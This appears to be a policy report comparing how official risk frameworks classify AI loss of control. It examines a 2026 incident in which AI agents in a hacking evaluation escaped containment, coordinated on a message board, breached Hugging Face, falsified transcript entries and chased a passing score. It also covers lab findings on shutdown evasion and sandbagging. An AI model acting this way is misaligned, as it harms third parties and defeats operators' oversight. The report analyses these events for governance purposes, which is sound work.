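The official name is "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The name therefore covers today's agents and does not imply a system smarter than people.

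The agencies contrast this definition with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system. A control incident starts with the AI system itself, which is the case in the table's row without a heading. The guidance also asks companies to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and it lists the copying of model weights as a particular concern.

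The word "uninstructed" limits the definition. The agencies treat an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden commands as instructed, so they don't class the episode as primarily a control incident. This distinction makes sense for record-keeping because the remedies differ, but the right label is often clear only after an investigation.

China's framework gained an appendix on agents a month before the guidance came out, so National Law Review overstates when it calls the guidance the first government effort to help designers and deployers with the risks of agents. However, the Chinese appendix is about everyday management, while the American practices are about training and testing.

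MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its core guide to incident response, perhaps adding a section on "misuse, malfunction, or other unintended actions". According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST had also asked for public comment on how to secure agents and planned separate guidance on protecting them.

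On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, set out ten principles for giving agents digital identities. Each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that people can withdraw. It could not alter the log of its own actions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* adds that NIST says current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

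The July 2026 breach may have sped up the new guidance, but NIST had already held its workshop on AI incidents in May, and it presents the ten practices as a step towards carrying out the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

A summit statement is much shorter than a NIST profile, and every government that signs it must accept the wording. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) nevertheless mentions control twice. The governments wrote that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". Recital 110 of the EU AI Act has the same phrase about alignment, which probably came from Bletchley.

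The phrase names misalignment as a cause but does not describe what losing control would look like. It was loose enough for 28 countries and the EU to accept, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts, both in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. They called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI but did not mention control or human oversight. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed a statement with the most precise wording on control of any summit text. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight",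 and gave three routes:

- getting around safeguards;
- manipulation and deception;
- copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

Researchers can test for each of these, but not for "issues of control". The ministers placed loss of control directly after chemical and biological weapons, and the statement treats it as a separate category by the criteria of this comparison. The British government's summary of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, pairs the same two risks.

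The ministers also admitted that the evidence was thin, noting "the importance of gathering further empirical data" on highly capable agents. In the same sentence, they acknowledged the need to prevent misuse and misalignment. The United States signed the statement. Two months later NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, faced much the same shortage of evidence and left loss of human control off its list of risks.

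China and Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, are not on the Seoul ministers' list. China's absence does not necessarily explain the sharper wording at Seoul, because China had accepted the Bletchley phrase and its own framework, published four months after Seoul, described AI trying to seize control from humans. The Seoul texts give no reason why China did not sign.

### The silence at Paris and New Delhi

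The ministers at Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which frontier AI's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The Paris statement of February 2025 does not name loss of control, so it sets no threshold for it. The United States and Britain, which had signed all the earlier texts, did not sign the Paris statement. The New Delhi statement of February 2026 does not name loss of control either. General phrases about safe or trustworthy AI may be broad enough to include control, so "nowhere" is a less certain label for these two texts than for NIST's list.

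Governments or agencies might leave out a risk because a rule about evidence excludes it, because the document covers only current uses, or because the parties could not agree on wording. Among these documents, only NIST's profile has its reasons on record. NIST stated its rule about evidence and limited the scope by excluding "future" systems. The scope was also narrow because the working group that informed the profile considered only governance, testing before release, tracing AI-generated content, and disclosing incidents. Compromise may have played a part too, since NIST consulted many groups, but that is a guess.

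Any explanation of why the later summit statements leave out loss of control is an inference. A rule requiring evidence for each risk is the least likely explanation for Paris, because the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published only weeks earlier, included test results on models that evade oversight. A change of subject is more plausible. Bletchley hosted a "Safety Summit", Paris an "Action Summit" and New Delhi an "Impact Summit", and hosts who want to talk about investment and access have less reason to mention loss of control.

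Diplomatic compromise is also a plausible explanation for the omission, since the easiest way to settle a dispute over a sentence is to delete it. However, it is unclear who would have objected. France and India, the two hosts, had both signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, so neither had a standing objection to naming the risk. The American position had changed when Trump revoked Biden's order three weeks before the Paris summit, but the United States did not sign the Paris statement.

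The Seoul Declaration shows that a document can omit loss of control without its signatories doubting the risk. All eleven signatories endorsed the ministers' wording on human oversight a day later, so the leaders most likely left the detail to their ministers.

### The case for leaving it out

The best defence of NIST's choice is that many of the profile's readers are organisations that buy and use generative AI, such as a hospital whose doctors rely on summaries of patient records. NIST warns that a confabulated summary could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The hospital can reduce that risk, for example by having staff check a sample of summaries each week. It can do almost nothing about a model that might one day copy itself, because the developer controls the training, the weights and most of the safeguards. If the hospital has one risk officer and more than 200 suggested actions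 to consider, an entry on runaway AI would take up time the officer could have spent preventing a known harm.

The Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar objection to the first draft of the EU's Code. Requiring evidence also protects the list from lobbying. Without that rule, any group with a vivid scenario could ask for an entry, and a list of fifty risks would not help anyone decide what to do.

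The defence works for the hospital, but NIST also addressed developers, including those who build "highly capable models", and they could test for evasion. NIST could have added an entry on loss of control and marked it as applying only to them, since it already warns that not every action applies to every reader.

The rule also fits badly with NIST's own definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. An unlikely event can still be a large risk if it is bad enough, but an evidence test applied before the two are combined removes such events without anyone weighing them. Official schemes differ widely in how much evidence they require before listing a risk.

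### When silence works as permission

The main objection to the omission is that companies may consider only the twelve risks NIST lists. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) that many authorities cite NIST's guidance as a preferred approach, and that following it is "evidence of an organization's risk-mitigation steps". This is sound legal advice, but it gives a company a reason to stop at those twelve. If its agent later escapes supervision, the company can produce a complete file even though nobody asked whether that could happen.

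NIST did not intend to limit organisations to the risks on its list. It suggests that they set up ways to identify emerging risks, and that they document any risk they cannot measure and explain why. A company that followed this advice would probably identify loss of control as a risk on its own. But NIST tagged the advice on emerging risks with human-AI configuration and confabulation, and the advice on unmeasurable risks only with information integrity. A compliance team that used the tags to sort the actions, as intended, would not connect either piece of advice with a model that resists its operators.

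"Permission" is in one sense too strong a word, because the profile is voluntary and could not have forbidden anything. The effect comes from the list's borrowed authority and grows as the list ages. In July 2024 NIST could fairly describe its omissions as provisional. By late 2026 NIST had helped write a definition of a control incident and ten practices for dealing with one, but a company that consulted only the risk profile would find neither.

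Omitting loss of human control from a summit statement does less damage of this kind, because companies don't audit themselves against summit statements. The omission instead harms the governments' own work. The Seoul ministers had set themselves a task with a deadline, and a later statement that doesn't mention the risk leaves no public record of whether they finished, postponed or abandoned the task.

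## Whether it is a distinct kind of risk: one 2026 incident under each classification

None of NIST's twelve risks covers a model that acts against its operator. Most of the bodies that do cover this wrote their definitions before a large real case existed to test them on. The July 2026 breach is such a case, and its classification differs noticeably across six official schemes.

### What happened in July 2026

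On 8 July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline and apart from one another reached the internet and set up a shared message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes that handle datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

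Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of their runs had already ended the day before, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit, because the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and halted the test. The known harm to Hugging Face was limited to stolen credentials, some internal data and code, and five customer datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that these datasets seem to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and nobody has reported an injury.

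The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and his colleagues at the testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it if they had got it by cheating. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI tools to read very long transcripts, so the details of the agents' motives are uncertain, but on either account no person had assigned the goal.

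### Six verdicts

Five of the six texts predate the breach. The UN panel examined it but called it only a warning, without deciding whether it met the panel's own definition. Every verdict in the table is therefore an interpretation of the text's wording, not an official finding.

| Scheme | Verdict | Deciding clause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | A malfunction, but not loss of control | Regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible" | Reading, fairly firm |
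| EU Code of Practice | Within the definition of loss of control; probably a serious incident for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubtful for the unreleased model | Ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"; the Act's exemption for research before marketing | Reading, arguable on the second point |
| California's SB 53 | Neither a catastrophe nor a reportable loss of control; perhaps reportable as deception | More than 50 casualties or 1 billion dollars; "death or bodily injury" | Reading, firm except on deception |
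| UN panel | Loss of control while it lasted | People "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" the system | Reading; the panel itself calls it a warning |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | Not the future risk of AI vying for control | The steps of self-replication, self-awareness and seeking power | Reading, fairly firm |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Information security, in part | Twelve headings, none for a model acting against its operator | Reading, firm |

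### Whether people had lost control and then regained it

Under the Safety Report's wording, the breach falls outside loss of control because OpenAI could still shut the model down. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and was stopping the evaluation runs within about a day. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI did not regain control in one step. It had already found one compromise of its systems on 5 July, taken the affected service offline and withdrawn the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights, so stopping the earlier agents had not been enough to keep later ones out.

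The recovery was also expensive. OpenAI rebuilt a research cluster and its storage, paused some training of its newest models, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But most of that spending was on precautions after the agents had stopped. Stopping them took a decision and some engineering. The breach could fit the definition if all the spending counted as the cost of regaining control, but that stretches the word "regaining".

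The breach still belongs under the Safety Report's heading of malfunctions, because the agents departed from what OpenAI intended and nobody had told them to attack another company. But it fits neither of the two entries under that heading. Unreliability means that a system fails at its task through error, and these agents were highly competent. Loss of control requires a condition that the breach didn't meet. A future edition would almost certainly still discuss the breach in the loss-of-control chapter, as evidence of behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

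The UN panel's definition gives the opposite answer because it covers the situation during the event. It probably applies even though OpenAI could have ended the test at any moment, because an operator that takes eleven days to learn that its agents have escaped cannot "stop" them "reliably".

The response to an earlier warning complicates that reading. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. If people can stop a system but choose not to, they have arguably kept control of it. That makes the weeks before the attack look more like passive loss of control, in which overseers let something through, and the attack itself like the active kind. Few documents provide for an event that combines the two.

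FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), a think-tank commentary, describes the system as having "gone rogue", but notes that the agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves out. The switch still worked mainly for that reason. If the agents had moved their weights elsewhere, the Safety Report's condition would have been much easier to meet.

### The law in Europe and California

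The breach fits the EU Code's definition of loss of control. It is less clear whether it was large enough to count as a systemic risk, but the Code requires signatories to assess what a model could do, so even a small event can be evidence of a large risk.

A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, and administrator-level access to another company's production systems would probably count as one. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, its first report would have been due by 25 July.

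It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its agents reached live systems, which made the test something like one. The exemption was not drafted with that situation in mind, and a court could rule either way. The case for applying the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger because a version of it is on sale. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The duty to report may therefore be based on GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, although that model did less of the damage.

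The agents' conduct matches two parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. However, the harm was far below the threshold. OpenAI's delayed research may have been costly, but it is hard to describe as property damage, and nothing disclosed suggests a loss of a billion dollars. The provision on reporting a loss of control does not apply either, because nobody was hurt, and the provision on model weights does not apply because the weights stayed where they were.

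The remaining category is deception, which SB 53 covers when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke deception. ExploitGym was a hacking test, so the exception seems not to apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries. These were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless these are different records.

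A developer would also have to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". It would be awkward for OpenAI to answer no, because it called the breach a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". If this provision applies, California's fifteen-day deadline expired on 4 August.

The clause most likely to require a report is the cybersecurity clause in Europe and the deception clause in California, not the clause on control.

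### The Chinese and American lists

The clause in China's second framework describes a chain of events that begins with a sudden leap in intelligence. OpenAI has reported no such leap and describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents did take the next step in the chain, acquiring outside resources, by using other people's credentials and computing power. They did not replicate themselves, and no one can test whether they were self-aware. Administrator rights were a means to a passing score, which is a poor match for competing with people for control of anything larger.

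Version 2.0's recommended "one-click control" would have ended the attack, but only once OpenAI knew about it. The break-in fits better among the framework's present-day risks from using AI. It would probably fit easily under the separate entries for agents in version 3.0.

On NIST's list, information security covers the break-in. The value chain entry also applies, because the agents got out through flaws, unknown to OpenAI, in another supplier's software. Neither category accounts for the agents' behaviour. The term "control incident", which NIST and two other agencies defined in October 2026, fits far better because it covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls.

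One action in the incident is harder to classify as "uninstructed". According to OpenAI, an agent hesitated because it judged an action on Hugging Face's systems to be unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The American agencies treat an agent that follows an attacker's hidden commands as instructed. Here, though, no person had instructed the agent that posted "GO", so the group as a whole was still acting on its own.

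### The view that it was a failure of ordinary cybersecurity

Many people who looked at the breach saw familiar mistakes. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the "default interpretation" is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, finds that the agents' techniques were largely the same as those of human hackers. In Scientific American, a researcher named Saxe suggests that more careful preparation might have kept the breach smaller, but he concedes that he lacks a detailed picture of how OpenAI had arranged its systems.

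According to OpenAI's own account, many of its research workloads shared a single credential. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signals. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore emphasizes how people responded to the alarms.

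On this view the event needs no new category. Schneier compares it to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet after an experiment got out of hand, and asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The comparison is useful, but that law depends largely on intent, and any intent the agents had is not obviously OpenAI's.

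The strongest evidence on the other side is that many agents knew the attack was outside their tasks and joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues found this in the transcripts, including for over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began. For many of the agents, this rules out the suggestion by Fortune (2026), made before the August reports, that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. A few agents refused and left, which suggests that the situation alone did not determine how the agents behaved. OpenAI also later found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had grown more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

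Some of the flaws the agents used were also previously unknown, so even a company that followed every standard practice would have had them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the technical findings, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

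OpenAI's experiments after the breach support the ordinary reading more than that reading's supporters seem to have noticed. The company found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. If that holds up, much of the danger came from a setup that OpenAI chose. But the finding is preliminary, OpenAI was evaluating its own models with a test it designed after the breach, and a model may behave better under familiar instructions without losing the tendency to attack.

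The security explanation seems right about how the agents got so far and what would have stopped them soonest, but it leaves out why hundreds of them went looking for a way in.

### What the malfunction reading and the security reading each miss

Classifying the breach as a malfunction directs attention to its cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the breach a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's brief, which similarly says the agents pursued a goal "developers had not assigned". The remedies that follow from this classification concern training. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

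Classifying the incident as a malfunction is of little use to the victim, Hugging Face, which had to close the security holes, rebuild machines and replace credentials whether or not the software attacking it was working as designed. The classification also implies a fault inside one system, but much of the trouble here came from agents taking on goals from one another.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, called the event a security incident (OpenAI, 2026). It was clearly one for Hugging Face, which spotted the intrusion, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, and called in the police. The security reading captures the speed of the incident and the harm to outsiders, which the malfunction reading tends to treat as a side effect.

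Hugging Face assumed that an attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open model. It was wrong, through no fault of its own. The agents carrying out the attack had their safeguards against misuse switched off for the test. Similar safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's response. Those models refused to analyse the attack logs because they could not tell a defender from a hacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

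Looking for an intruder may have delayed OpenAI's response. Once responders traced the odd activity of 27 June to one of the company's own evaluations, they probably considered the alert explained, though the same behavior by an outsider would have been an emergency. Schneier similarly suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Treated as a security matter, the event looks more or less alarming depending on whose agents were involved, even though that had no bearing on what the agents could do.

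An incident can fall into more than one category. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the attack to "malfunction and unauthorized use" and records harm to property. An AI system generated that description, which does not represent the OECD's official view. The description is still a fair summary, and omits only whether anyone could have stopped the agents.

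### Whether a separate category adds anything

The best case for a separate category comes from what happened inside OpenAI before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the security team dealt with the compromised service on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant. If the company had had a name for agents escaping their limits, and a rule about whom to tell, someone might have connected the agent's behaviour with the compromised service.

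OpenAI has since written a rule that, for the most severe alerts about misaligned behaviour, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This differs from the reaction on 27 June, and it makes sense only if someone regards an agent outside its limits as a special kind of event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* similarly matches the breach to a list of loss-of-control indicators, including the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The list is useful because each indicator can appear well before any harm.

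However, OpenAI did not need a government to create a loss-of-control category, and the official categories would have done little. The EU Code's compulsory category may not have covered the model that drove the attack, and California's applied only if there was an injury.

The breach looks different from both an attack and a fault in one respect. Hugging Face could see the agents but could not switch them off, while OpenAI could have switched them off at any time but did not see them for a week and a half. In an ordinary attack, the people who can stop it don't want to, and in an ordinary fault, the harm usually appears where the operator is monitoring. Here OpenAI would gladly have stopped the agents if anyone had known whom to call. Neither the malfunction heading nor the security heading directs officials to that problem first.

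This distinction is modest and rests on one case. The case does not show that the agents would have resisted being switched off. The investigators' terms of reference excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

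## How much evidence each classification asks for, and what exists

The July 2026 breach showed that AI agents could escape their limits and attack another company. It did not establish how likely a severe or permanent loss of control is, and there is no agreed estimate. Official bodies have classified the risk anyway, but they differ widely in how much evidence they require before listing a risk.

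### Six standards of proof

The table runs roughly from the least demanding standard to the most demanding.

| Standard | Where it applies | What someone must show | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk "cannot be excluded" | China's framework | That nobody can rule it out | The drafting committee |
| A plausible scenario | EU Code of Practice | That the remaining risk is acceptable, since assessment is compulsory | The provider |
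| A scientific synthesis | International AI Safety Report, UN panel | That relevant research exists, with a fair account of what experts dispute | The scientists writing it |
| A foreseeable and material risk | California, New York and Illinois | That a model could contribute to more than 50 casualties or 1 billion dollars of damage in one incident | The developer, about its own models |
| A likelihood band | UK National Risk Register | A probability for a reasonable worst case within two or five years | Government analysts |
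| An existing empirical record | NIST's generative AI profile | That researchers have already studied the risk | NIST's staff |

The order is only rough because the standards measure different things. NIST accepted chemical and biological weapons as a risk based on studies that found language models gave little extra help. In a risk register, the same studies would have led to a low likelihood score. Under California's definition, a risk can be foreseeable even if it has never happened, and the developer does not have to give its probability.

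The effect of missing evidence, shown in the last column, matters as much as the amount of evidence. Under the EU Code, missing evidence counts against the provider, which has to justify its decision to go ahead. Under California's statute, it helps the developer, which can conclude that a catastrophe was not foreseeable. Registers usually leave out a risk when evidence for it is missing.

The differing definitions make the evidence harder to assess, because a wiped database counts as evidence of the risk itself under the EU's wording but only as a possible early sign of it under the Safety Report's.

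### Scoring a risk with no agreed probability

An example with invented figures shows why a register handles this risk badly. A government scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Its bands for likelihood over five years are under 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and over 25 per cent.

Analysts put the chance of a severe flood at 10 per cent and the damage at £2 billion, which is impact band 3. They agree that a permanent loss of control over the country's payment systems would cost £2 trillion, which is band 5, but their estimates of its probability range from 0.01 to 10 per cent.

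| Threat | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 10% | £2 billion | £200 million | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Loss of control, low estimate | 0.01% | £2 trillion | £200 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Loss of control, high estimate | 10% | £2 trillion | £200 billion | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Loss of control, no estimate | Unknown | £2 trillion | Unknown | None |

On the low estimate, loss of control and the flood have the same expected harm, but the flood scores more than twice as high. On the high estimate, loss of control has a thousand times the flood's expected harm but less than twice its score. The bands compress large differences in harm into a few points. If the analysts leave the likelihood blank, the risk drops out of the ranking, just as it would if they had judged it impossible.

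It would be easier for the analysts to ask only whether the probability is at least 0.01 per cent. Even the sceptic accepts that it is, and at that level loss of control matters as much as the flood. The analysts can therefore agree that the risk deserves an entry without agreeing on an exact probability.

This shortcut becomes dangerous as the assumed damage grows. If the damage were a thousand times greater, the break-even probability would fall to one in ten million, and no evidence could distinguish a chance that small from zero. Any scenario would then qualify for the register if its assumed damage were large enough.

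### Laboratory tests

Laboratory results are the largest body of evidence. They include the tests in the Safety Report and others cited in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The paper cites systems that rewrote their own standing instructions to preserve their goals, deleted the models meant to succeed them, and bypassed shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports that systems have broken safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid being shut down. It found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate their instructions.

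These results show that a behaviour is possible. They provide little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, because researchers often design the situation to provoke it.

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is a further difficulty because it makes it possible for a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. According to the UN panel, a model might sandbag on a person's instructions or by its own choice. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's research agenda called abilities and behaviours that undermine control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and treated them as early warnings of loss of control.

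Evaluation awareness makes reassuring test results less reliable than worrying ones. A model that copies itself to another server during a test has shown that it can, but a model that doesn't may be deliberately hiding the ability (sandbagging). Worrying results can also mislead, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario might do what the scenario seems to invite even if it would not do so in real use.

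Outsiders also see only part of the results. According to the UN panel, the companies being evaluated design most of the methods, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel compares this unfavourably with the independent testing of medicines and aircraft. The Singapore agenda adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so a company's own staff may struggle to check that oversight.

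Test results are enough for the Chinese and EU standards and for a scientific synthesis. They also seem to satisfy NIST's standard, since there is now plenty of research on existing models. For California's, they are better evidence of foreseeability than of scale. A developer that has watched its model disable a monitor in a test can hardly call the same behaviour unforeseeable, but no laboratory result has shown that such behaviour would kill 50 people. For a risk register, test results can inform an expert's estimate of likelihood but cannot replace it.

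### Incidents besides the July breach

About five other cases became public in the weeks after the breach. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites three that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity evaluations, one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, and the escape of the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3 from its test environment. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, that the cases went back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The accounts mention no deaths or injuries.

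Incidents show, as laboratory tests cannot, that models do these things to real systems belonging to people who never agreed to take part. They also show which safeguards failed. But five cases do not give a rate, because nobody has published the number of agent runs in which nothing went wrong. The Loss of Control Observatory's count of hundreds of incidents does not give a rate either, and its definition includes much milder events.

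The timing is also hard to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask whether the cluster of cases at two leading companies is a coincidence or means that models have crossed a shared threshold of ability. It could also mean that companies searched their records after OpenAI's disclosure and found cases that had been there for months, as the April dates at Anthropic suggest. The public reports vary in detail and rigour, and without the exact instructions the agents received, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a model's own tendencies from the effects of a badly written test.

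Carelessness also accounts for some of the incidents. The Singapore agenda concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If companies adopted those methods, the number of incidents would fall even with no change in the models' tendencies.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If agents capable of causing one had existed for three years, and the chance of a catastrophe had been 63 per cent each year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that none would have occurred. Three years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out even a very high yearly risk, and the newest models have been in use for only months.

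The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale that avoids probabilities altogether. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which track agreed warning signs of a threat. The paper lists seven:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift in behaviour

Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures do not work. At level 1 the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated cases in live use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three signs in a single case, deliberate concealment, and measurable harm.

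The July breach arguably meets every condition for level 4 except "widespread". The agents acquired resources without permission, falsified records, and pursued a goal that OpenAI had not set. The situation in late 2026 is therefore probably level 3 or 4, depending on whether meeting one condition is enough and whether a test that reaches live systems counts as live use. This ambiguity is a weakness, but officials could fix it with better wording, whereas better wording could not fix a missing probability. In February the same paper acknowledged that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", which would need revising now.

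### What experts believe

Expert judgement is the only type of evidence that produces a probability directly. The fullest recent source on national security opinion is the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which the Institute for Security and Technology ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it. Among those 111, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The rest were mostly academics, technologists and other specialists.

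The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or higher. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent and clustered towards the two ends. Relatively few respondents seem to have given an estimate near the median, which makes it a poor summary.

It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. A web summary of the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". That is close to the Safety Report's 2025 definition and much stricter than the wording in the full report. (The summary also misreports the median, as if a third of respondents expected the scenario to happen.) Answers to other questions suggest that many respondents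 had something milder in mind. Only 26 per cent gave a probability of 10 per cent or more to an AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent. They may have pictured a loss of control that people later reverse, though they could also consistently believe that people might lose control for good without mass deaths.

The survey paper acknowledges limits in its sample. The institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worry about AI are probably over-represented, and all participants were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, also published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. However, two of the survey's four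 authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation.

The survey closed one day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says she is sure the recent incidents would have influenced the results. The figures are best read as a baseline from before the breach became public.

Two further answers are relevant to how useful evidence will be when it arrives. Asked whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields, 39 per cent of respondents were confident and 39 per cent were sceptical. Asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system in cybersecurity, 48 per cent said it would depend entirely on how the operators had set the system up, and nobody was highly confident. Even in this worried group, 72 per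 cent named misuse by adversaries among their top three threats from AI to US security, while 39 per cent named people gradually ceding agency to AI.

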